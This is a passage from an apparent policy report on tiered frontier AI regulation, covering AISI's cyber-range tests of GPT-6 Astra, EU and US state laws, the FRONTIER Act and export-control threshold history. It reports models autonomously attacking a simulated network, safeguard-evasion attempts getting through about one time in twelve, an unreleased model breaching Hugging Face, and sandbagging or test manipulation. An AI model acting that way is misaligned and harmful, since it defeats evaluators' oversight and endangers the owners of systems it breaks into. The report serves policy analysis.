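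An exporter of chemical reactors can read the control list before it asks the Bureau of Industry and Security for a ruling, but under Executive Order 14409 a developer has no comparable list to read first and can only ask.

### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a detailed report on how OpenAI's models performed on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. The new range, Zero Energy, had stronger defences, and its designers had not planted a way in.

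Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest account of the design. AISI built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its architecture. The network represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Corporate, management and research systems each have a separate directory of accounts and permissions, so taking over one does not automatically give access to the others. The defences include single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on individual machines and a dedicated computer for administrators.

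Each model started on a machine loaded with security tools. It could reach the network but had no login details for it. AISI told the models to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research network and gave them no hints. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows systems an attacker can often use it in place of the password. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards and kept the exercise offline.

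| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost per success | $168 | $429 | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

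Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability on this network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78 per cent, it would succeed in all twelve independent runs less than 5 per cent of the time. This calculation does not apply to other networks, because AISI used the same one for every run.

A setup error also made the task easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into those exposed to the outside. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they worked poorly in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and no human or AI defenders were watching for intruders.

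The network was also unusual in that it was small, had no real users or old, neglected systems, and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services. Some of these differences probably made the attack harder. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He adds that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. He still thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

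AISI tested a pre-release version of the model. OpenAI responded that it had released the model with stricter safeguards and required extra security checks for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

### What the result implies for the "Critical" rating

In August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI wrote that the model's preliminary evaluations were strong enough that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability, its highest cyber level. A model meets the definition if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

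Zero Energy provides little evidence about the first route, since it was a single simulated network and the definition requires many real systems. It is much better evidence for the second, because the models received only a goal, devised their own methods and worked without help. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, AISI thinks this behaviour supports OpenAI's judgement that both models meet the Critical threshold. But because of the router error, the attack did not really run from start to finish, and the network was only partly hardened, since it had no active defenders and some protections were switched off.

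Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. Astra also scored only 52 per cent on tasks requiring it to evade detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. The two evaluations are compatible if Irregular used a stricter meaning of "hardened" than AISI did, and OpenAI's definition does not specify what the word means. Treating both models as Critical is reasonable as a precaution, but a legal threshold would have to specify which defences a target needs before breaking into it counts.

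OpenAI released Astra despite the rating. The company's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in internal tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher refusal rate reduces the risk from the public version, but roughly one request in twelve still got through and the underlying capability is unchanged.

### Where testing falls short

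A test shows the least that a model can do. Evaluators may give it poor tools, too little time or clumsy instructions, and someone else may later get much better results from it. AISI thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human partner could improve on its results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Its staff had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range took five months to build and can no longer distinguish between the best models.

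Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, among the capabilities it is still learning to evaluate, and Anthropic warns that AI systems may become increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing". This mainly undermines results that suggest a model lacks a capability, because a model could repeatedly fail to break into a network on purpose but cannot fake a successful break-in. A regulator should therefore ask for much stronger evidence that a model is below a threshold than that it is above one.

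Tests also come late, though developers can run them on unfinished versions, as OpenAI did with Astra. After the results, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. But another unreleased OpenAI model had already breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test required only before release would have come too late to prevent the breach. The early access in Executive Order 14409 has the same limitation.

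Most of these judgements also come from the company that wants to sell the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. The company's policy requires outside review only in limited cases, such as when a model has passed the AI research threshold and the company has removed important information from its public report. Anthropic says that third parties would ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

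Developers also write the thresholds. Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in April and July 2026 and its threshold for novel weapons in May. In August, OpenAI said that it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. Each change may be an improvement, and Anthropic publishes a record of its changes. But under export controls, an exporter that classifies its own reactor cannot also rewrite the control list. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the 2025 version barely specified which evaluations would count, so even an unchanged threshold left the company plenty of discretion.

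Developers sometimes assess their own models strictly. OpenAI gave Astra its most serious cyber rating, although doing so somewhat disrupted the company's plans, months before AISI published supporting evidence. The public could trust that rating more than a reassuring one, because the company had little reason to exaggerate the danger.

Government testing removes the commercial conflict of interest but can create a problem if the results stay secret. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects to giving the job to the NSA, an intelligence agency, and asks who will learn the results. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't plan for it, and outsiders can't tell whether the NSA applies it equally to every company.

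### Compute first, evaluation second

Some of these problems are less serious if a compute threshold determines which models are tested and the test results determine the developer's duties, as Heim and Koessler propose. A developer that expected to cross the threshold would know before training that it had to arrange evaluations, and it could schedule some of them during the training run.

Running the tests costs far less than training a model. Twelve attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000, while training the model in the worked example would take more than $8 million of chip time at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Designing tests that are hard and realistic enough is more expensive, which is a good reason for a public body to build them once and use them on every developer's models. Independent testing would also reduce concerns about self-assessment.

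Haigh, of the NCSC, cites AISI reporting that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. Some of these could still fall below a fixed compute threshold. A regulator could catch more of them by running a short, inexpensive set of tests on widely used models below the threshold and reserving the full evaluation for those that score well. Neither step prevents sandbagging or poor testing, so a low score would still need careful interpretation.

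Secrecy is easier to limit. Evaluators have good reason to keep the test tasks confidential, because developers could train on published ones and attackers could learn from them, but the threshold itself can still be public. School examiners publish the syllabus and withhold the questions until the exam. Similarly, the NSA could publish the capabilities that make a model a covered frontier model and classify only the tasks it uses to test for them.

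## Which duties attach to which tier

Drafters can base a tier on the model, the company that trained it, or how it is used. The EU AI Act's tiers for general-purpose models depend on the model, so a start-up and Google take on the same duties if each trains one with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. American state laws combine a test of the model with a test of the developer's revenue. The EU also has tiers based on use. An employer that uses an AI system to rank job applicants will face the rules for "high-risk" systems, however little compute was used to train the underlying model. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

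In all the schemes below, a developer in a higher tier keeps the duties of the lower ones. The schemes differ more over who can move a model or company between tiers. If a numerical threshold alone determines the tier, developers can predict the outcome, but nobody can move a dangerous model that falls below the threshold into a higher tier. An official with discretion can do so, but the developer then needs a way to contest the decision.

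### The EU AI Act

The lower tier covers every general-purpose model on the EU market. AI Tech Connect lists that tier's duties as technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, though open-source models are exempt from some. The upper tier, for models with systemic risk, adds evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security.

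Most models enter the upper tier because they are presumed to belong there once their training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider can try to rebut this presumption when it notifies the Commission, but the model stays in the tier if the Commission rejects the provider's arguments.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its reach, which is presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons. The Commission could use this power on a distilled version of the worked model that took only 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. In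 export control, BIS has a similar power. It can tell an exporter in writing that a particular item needs a licence, even if the list does not require one.

The Act describes its duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the detail. The code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while its safety and security chapter is only for the upper tier. Companies that sign can show compliance by following the code, while others have to show that their own methods are adequate. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

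The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that this summer's amendments did not change the 2026 date. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

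### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws use nearly the same tiers. According to American Legal Blogger (2026), they apply to "frontier developers", which use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and reserve some provisions for "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

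Illinois has also enacted SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version one chamber sent to the other, places few duties on the lower tier. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, giving the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments in the release report, hire an outside auditor every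 year and send the state quarterly summaries of risks from their internal use of models.

The main penalties in Illinois' frontier AI law apply only to large developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. A small developer that failed to report an incident would break the law, but the penalty section would not apply to it.

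New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident. California gives them 15 days, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* noted when SB 53 was still a bill. The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In the Illinois text, theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose weights turned up on a foreign server might have nothing to report until someone was hurt.

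### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. In September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relied mainly on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The leading bill is H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026.

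The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers:

- A **frontier developer** has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- A **large** frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A **very large** one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

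The revenue and spending thresholds are totals for the previous 36 months, so $1 billion means an average of about $333 million a year. The company has to meet both tests, counting its affiliates' revenue and spending. Illinois counts companies under direct or indirect control, but the federal definition mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the federal definition would leave out a lab's direct parent company. This is probably a drafting error, but a company near the threshold could try to use it.

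The lowest tier has duties similar to those in Illinois, but with a broader definition of an incident that includes any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. Large developers must also publish a framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly outside audit. The audit checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

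In the top tier, a very large developer must hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as making the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It reports at least every six months, and if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Assessors will struggle to apply the standard consistently, because there is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

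The Commerce Department can raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but cannot lower them. The bill requires officials to consider algorithmic progress when they set the thresholds, yet such progress is a reason to lower the compute threshold. Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

The emergency powers apply to frontier developers of every size. The Secretary can use a two-stage procedure to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind.

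A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent. Once the order is issued, the developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The Secretary has 30 days to decide. The order lasts at most 45 days, so if both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order.

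A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Except on constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order before the final order is issued, so the government could halt a model for over six weeks without a judge examining the evidence. Orders also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, new models trained largely on its outputs, so developers cannot use distillation to avoid an order.

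As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. The bill had 11 co-sponsors in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unless this Congress passes it, the bill will lapse in January and have to be reintroduced.

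### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has been showing members of Congress a rival bill, which Politico published in October. It builds on Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which covers a developer if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework says a capability threshold may make sense later. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but a company below both financial thresholds has no duties under it.

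Under Anthropic's proposed bill, covered developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators, who would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, would review them. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other agency could act, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

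Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In remarks collected by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock warns that without licensing, auditors will compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the FRONTIER Act's middle tier and to Illinois, where auditors must be competent and independent but don't need a licence.

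The dispute over the judge is harder to settle. Bullock accepts that someone who distrusts the executive branch might reasonably want weaker shutdown powers, since a president could use them against a disfavoured company. Anthropic has reason to worry, because the US government made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Reuters. Involving a judge need not cause much delay, since federal courts can issue temporary orders within a day. The standard of proof is a bigger obstacle. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the draft, points out that the agency would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. A government with good but incomplete evidence could lose.

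| Scheme | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | General-purpose model, usually above 10^23 FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10^25 FLOP or designation | Also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Same |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; large: $500 million revenue | Release and incident reports; large: safety framework | $1 million per violation |
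| New York RAISE Act | Same | Similar | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Similar; large: also yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 operations; two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Release and incident reports; large: framework and audit; very large: licensed assessor | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
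| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | Tests, safety plan, incident reports, outside evaluation | Fines tied to global revenue, in the June framework |

### The worked model under each scheme

Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue and $8 billion in yearly AI spending trains the worked model, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. In the EU, the model falls in the upper tier unless the company rebuts the presumption. Anthropic's proposal would cover it too. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act would not, because the model has only about an eighth of the compute they require. If the company also had a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the company would be a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act, but its framework would have to cover only its frontier models, which would not include the worked model.

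A laboratory with 60 staff might train the same model. It earns $20 million a year and spends $100 million, so it could afford the chip time, which costs about $8 million at 2024 prices. The American laws and the FRONTIER Act still would not apply, and neither would Anthropic's proposal, because the laboratory meets neither money test. In the EU it would have the same duties as the large company, but the fine could be far heavier relative to its turnover. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, and 3 per cent of this laboratory's turnover is only about $600,000. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists tailored penalty caps for smaller companies among this year's changes, though in the original Act the equivalent caps did not cover fines on model providers.

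A model with ten times the compute, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, would exceed every threshold in the table. The large company would need a safety framework in all three states, a yearly audit in Illinois and, under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed assessor. The laboratory could still afford the chip time, roughly $84 million, if it spread the cost over more than a year. It would need no framework or auditor anywhere in the United States, but it would have to publish release reports and disclose incidents, and the FRONTIER Act would expose it to daily fines and emergency orders.

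### Company size as a measure of risk

The usual reason for exempting small developers, given in Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, is to spare start-ups whose models pose little risk. The paper's example cut-offs were about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Size is also easy to check from a company's accounts. The fixed costs of an audit would burden a small firm much more, and the most capable models have so far come mainly from companies with billions to spend.

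That pattern may not last. Suppose the 60-person laboratory's larger model gives novices serious help with a pathogen. In Illinois, its release report could describe the model's languages and intended uses and leave out the danger, because only large developers have to summarise risk assessments. The statute would not require the laboratory to test for the danger either. The Secretary of Commerce could halt the model under the FRONTIER Act, but only after somebody discovered the danger. If the laboratory achieved the same ability with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the Secretary could not use that power at all. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models may come to pose catastrophic risk, but leaves the problem to later legislation.

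Revenue is a particularly poor test for a laboratory that has raised a lot of money and sold little. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion in three years and earned $10 million would sit in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, because the bill requires both high revenue and high spending for a higher tier. Anthropic's version would cover it by requiring only one of the two. The same change would fix this part of the bill, although the revenue threshold would then need to be much higher than $50 million.

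A rich firm with a harmless model presents the opposite problem. A retailer might spend $12 billion in three years on AI, mostly on warehouse robots, and then train a general model above 10^26 operations to produce advertisements. Under the FRONTIER Act it would need a licensed assessor, even if tests showed that the model was useless for weapons or hacking. Unlike in the EU, it would have no way to rebut its tier. The retailer could afford this, but the greater problem might be taking up the time of qualified assessors, who could be scarce. The bill provides for annual reports on whether there are enough of them.

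Overregulating the retailer wastes some money and expertise, but failing to catch the laboratory's model could contribute to a mass-casualty attack. Company size is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding who pays for continuous outside assessment, but a bad one for deciding who must check whether a model is dangerous. A better law would require every developer above the compute threshold to run a basic set of tests, and would let an official move a small developer to a higher tier if the results were alarming. The EU's power to designate models comes close to this, but the state laws and the FRONTIER Act have no equivalent.

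### The export control ladder

Export controls are also tiered. Some exports need no licence, some qualify for a licence exception, and others need a licence that BIS grants or refuses case by case. For the most sensitive combinations of item and buyer, BIS applies a presumption of denial, so it expects to refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to.

The lower steps of export control have fairly close counterparts in AI law. A model below every threshold resembles a sale that needs no licence. A developer that publishes its framework and release report, then releases its model without seeking approval, is much like an exporter using a licence exception.

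None of the AI schemes has a general licensing step. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without a current registration statement on file, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, and the bill gives Commerce no power to reject a model based on it.

An emergency order can stop a model as firmly as a denied licence stops a sale. However, the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order, whereas an exporter facing a presumption of denial has to persuade BIS to grant the licence. The developer would also have better access to the courts, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review. An exporter that loses its appeal inside the Commerce Department usually has no further recourse.

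Export control steps apply to each sale, so they depend on the buyer and sometimes on the quantity. Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* describes a January 2025 rule on AI chips under which buyers in a middle tier of countries could get the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips without a licence. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. AI tiers mostly don't depend on the customer. The exception is the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which lets the Secretary restrict a model for particular people, purposes or channels of access. An order could stop a developer from offering fine-tuning to one group of customers but leave its public chatbot running, much as BIS can license a sale to one buyer and refuse it to another.

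## How export control lists set and revise their thresholds

Whether a computer needs an export licence depends on its speed, so officials have to choose the speed at which control begins. They also have to keep changing it, because a limit that covers only supercomputers one year may cover office machines a few years later. One entry on the lists, for software used in hacking, avoids this problem because it has no numerical threshold, but it has had other problems.

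### Supercomputers and their moving limits

The United States and Japan began jointly controlling supercomputer exports in 1984. For seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines, under terms they didn't publish, and manufacturers came to suspect that licensing decisions were arbitrary. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, describes how Commerce proposed the first public definition in December 1988. The proposal set the threshold at 160 million floating-point operations per second, the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s machine.

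In 1990 CoCom, the Cold War forum that preceded the Wassenaar Arrangement, adopted a measure called composite theoretical performance (CTP). It combined a computer's peak rates for several kinds of arithmetic, adjusted for the length of the numbers involved, into one figure in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Exporters could calculate it from the hardware specification. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces most of the increases in the control thresholds up to 2002.

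| Year | Limit | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 Mtops | The definition of a supercomputer, agreed with Japan |
| 1994 | 1,500 Mtops | The same definition |
| 1996 | 2,000 Mtops for military buyers, 7,000 for others | Licences for Russia, China, India, Pakistan and similar destinations |
| 2000 | 28,000 Mtops | Licences for that group, military or not |
| 2002 | 190,000 Mtops | Licences for that group |
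| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | The control list entry for digital computers, under a new measure |
| 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops | The same entry |

These limits applied to slightly different things, but from 1991 to 2002 they rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about every thirteen months, and still lagged behind the market. In the early 1990s, an ordinary computer needed an export licence if it ran faster than 12.5 Mtops, roughly the speed of a common Intel 486 machine, according to Washington Monthly. By the summer of 1993, manufacturers were preparing to mass-produce computers that ran at about 200 Mtops, 16 times the licence limit and slightly above the threshold for a supercomputer.

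By 2006 the measure itself, composite theoretical performance (CTP), had failed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that CTP counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips could by then do in bulk for sound and video, and so overstated those chips' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. CTP also failed to distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from specialised "vector" computers, which were more useful for weapons research. Officials considered counting processors or adding memory and connection speeds to the measure, but these alternatives were hard to define or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers.

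The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only operations on 64-bit numbers. The exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor and by 0.3 if it isn't, then adds the results to get a total in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The 2006 limit of 0.75 WT was equivalent to a peak rate of about 0.83 trillion operations per second for a vector computer and 2.5 trillion for a cluster of non-vector processors. BIS called the lower weight a "rough approximation" of how the two types compared across a range of applications, so the formula includes a judgement about usefulness as well as a measurement of speed.

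Officials chose the 0.75 WT limit partly by studying what the Defense and Energy Departments bought and used, and partly by looking at what China could already build from ordinary parts. The limit rose from 29 WT to 70 WT in 2023 because business servers with 32 processors were approaching the old limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that Wassenaar members picked 70 WT to leave room for "a few years' growth".

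### The floor and the ceiling

Goodman and his co-authors wanted to replace bargaining between industry and government with a repeatable method. They argue that control makes sense only if an important military problem requires a fast computer, a hostile country has the skills to work on that problem, and officials can prevent that country from getting the computer.

The floor is the speed of the fastest computer that a hostile country can get despite export controls, either because it builds its own or because Western machines of that speed are too hard to track. A limit below the floor burdens exporters without stopping anyone. To judge which machines could be tracked, the study looked at a machine's size, age and price, how many the maker had sold, whether it sold them through dealers, and whether a buyer could add processors without the maker's help. Companies' estimates of how many units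 they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The study assumed that a model could no longer be controlled about two years after it first shipped, as a second-hand market developed. On that basis, it put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995 and forecast that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 by the end of the decade.

To find the ceiling, the researchers asked people who ran military computing projects for the least powerful computer on which each job would still be worth doing. The answer often depended on time, since a computer that takes a month to break a code may be useless if the message matters only today. The researchers excluded jobs that were already possible below the floor, because controls couldn't prevent them. Among the rest, one cluster of jobs, including processing some radar images, began at about 7,000 Mtops, and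 another, including weather forecasts for military operations, began at about 10,000. The ceiling was therefore about 7,000, and a sensible limit lay between 5,000 and 7,000.

Most of the applications examined needed less computing power than the floor, so controls could no longer restrict them. These included all the basic work in nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, the traditional reasons for controlling supercomputers. The gap between the floor and the most demanding military uses also tends to close over time, because ordinary computers get faster and better algorithms let existing applications run on smaller machines. It stays open only if new and more demanding military uses keep appearing.

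The figures look more exact than the method behind them was. The researchers had about three months, could not check all their data, and took their requirements from American users. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that scientists with poorer hardware may find ways to do the same job with less computing power, which would lower the ceiling.

*Building on the Basics* (1995) was much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced that October. The 1996 rules set thresholds of 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers in Russia and China and 10,000 for a less sensitive group of countries. GAO, the audit office of Congress, later said the study found that controls below 7,000 would cost too much. The 7,000 figure is closer to the study's forecast for 1997 than to its estimate for 1995, but a limit that takes months to change has to anticipate changes in the lowest level that can practically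 be controlled.

Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise in 1998 with Patrick Homer. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, they found controls still viable but much weaker, because few applications clearly met all the conditions. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, so ordinary shops were selling computers in the range that the 1995 study had recommended controlling.

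### Applying the method to the worked model

The same reasoning can test a proposed export limit for models, although several of the numbers are missing.

1. **Choose a measure.** Training compute is the obvious counterpart to Mtops, and the worked model has 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Like Mtops, it leaves out things that matter, such as the quality of the training data.

2. **Find the floor.** An open-weight model raises the floor on the day of its release, without the two-year delay that the Stanford study assumed for computers. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese open-weight model, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's figures, so the floor is at least that high. It is probably much higher, since by AISI's estimate open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to six months. But many developers don't publish their training compute.

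3. **Find the ceiling.** For each dangerous use, an official would need to know the smallest training run that produces a model capable of it. Nobody has such a list. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but this doesn't give a minimum in FLOP. A smaller model might also succeed with better tools or more computation during use.

4. **Compare them.** Suppose the floor were 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the easiest dangerous use above it needed 2 × 10^25. A limit of 10^25 would fall between the two and catch the worked model. A limit just under 2 × 10^25 would leave the worked model free at no cost to security. If the floor were instead 3 × 10^25, a foreign buyer could download a model trained with more compute for nothing, and requiring a licence for the worked model would achieve very little.

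The missing inputs are therefore the true floor, the minimum compute for each dangerous use, and how fast both are changing. It is also unknown how well the developer can protect the weights. A closed model with a few copies and no dealers looks as controllable as an old supercomputer, but a thief could carry the example model's five terabytes of weights out on a hard drive.

Only the ceiling applies fully to tiered obligations, because lawmakers still need to set thresholds below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. The floor, which is the level foreign buyers can already get elsewhere, matters for rules that try to keep something from those buyers. A duty to test a model or report incidents applies to the developer regardless of what other people can download, so lawmakers can reasonably set its threshold below the floor.

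### AI chips and designing to the limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended performance limits to the chips that train AI models, to slow China's military modernisation. The new entry, 3A090, covered a chip only if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

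BIS later named the score total processing performance (TPP). Its formula is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication followed by one addition. Manufacturers usually count it as two operations, so TPP equals the advertised peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. An Nvidia H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

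989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but its score is the same for both because the score multiplies speed by bit length. This stops a manufacturer from lowering the score by quoting speed at a different precision. If the results differ between precisions, the highest one counts.

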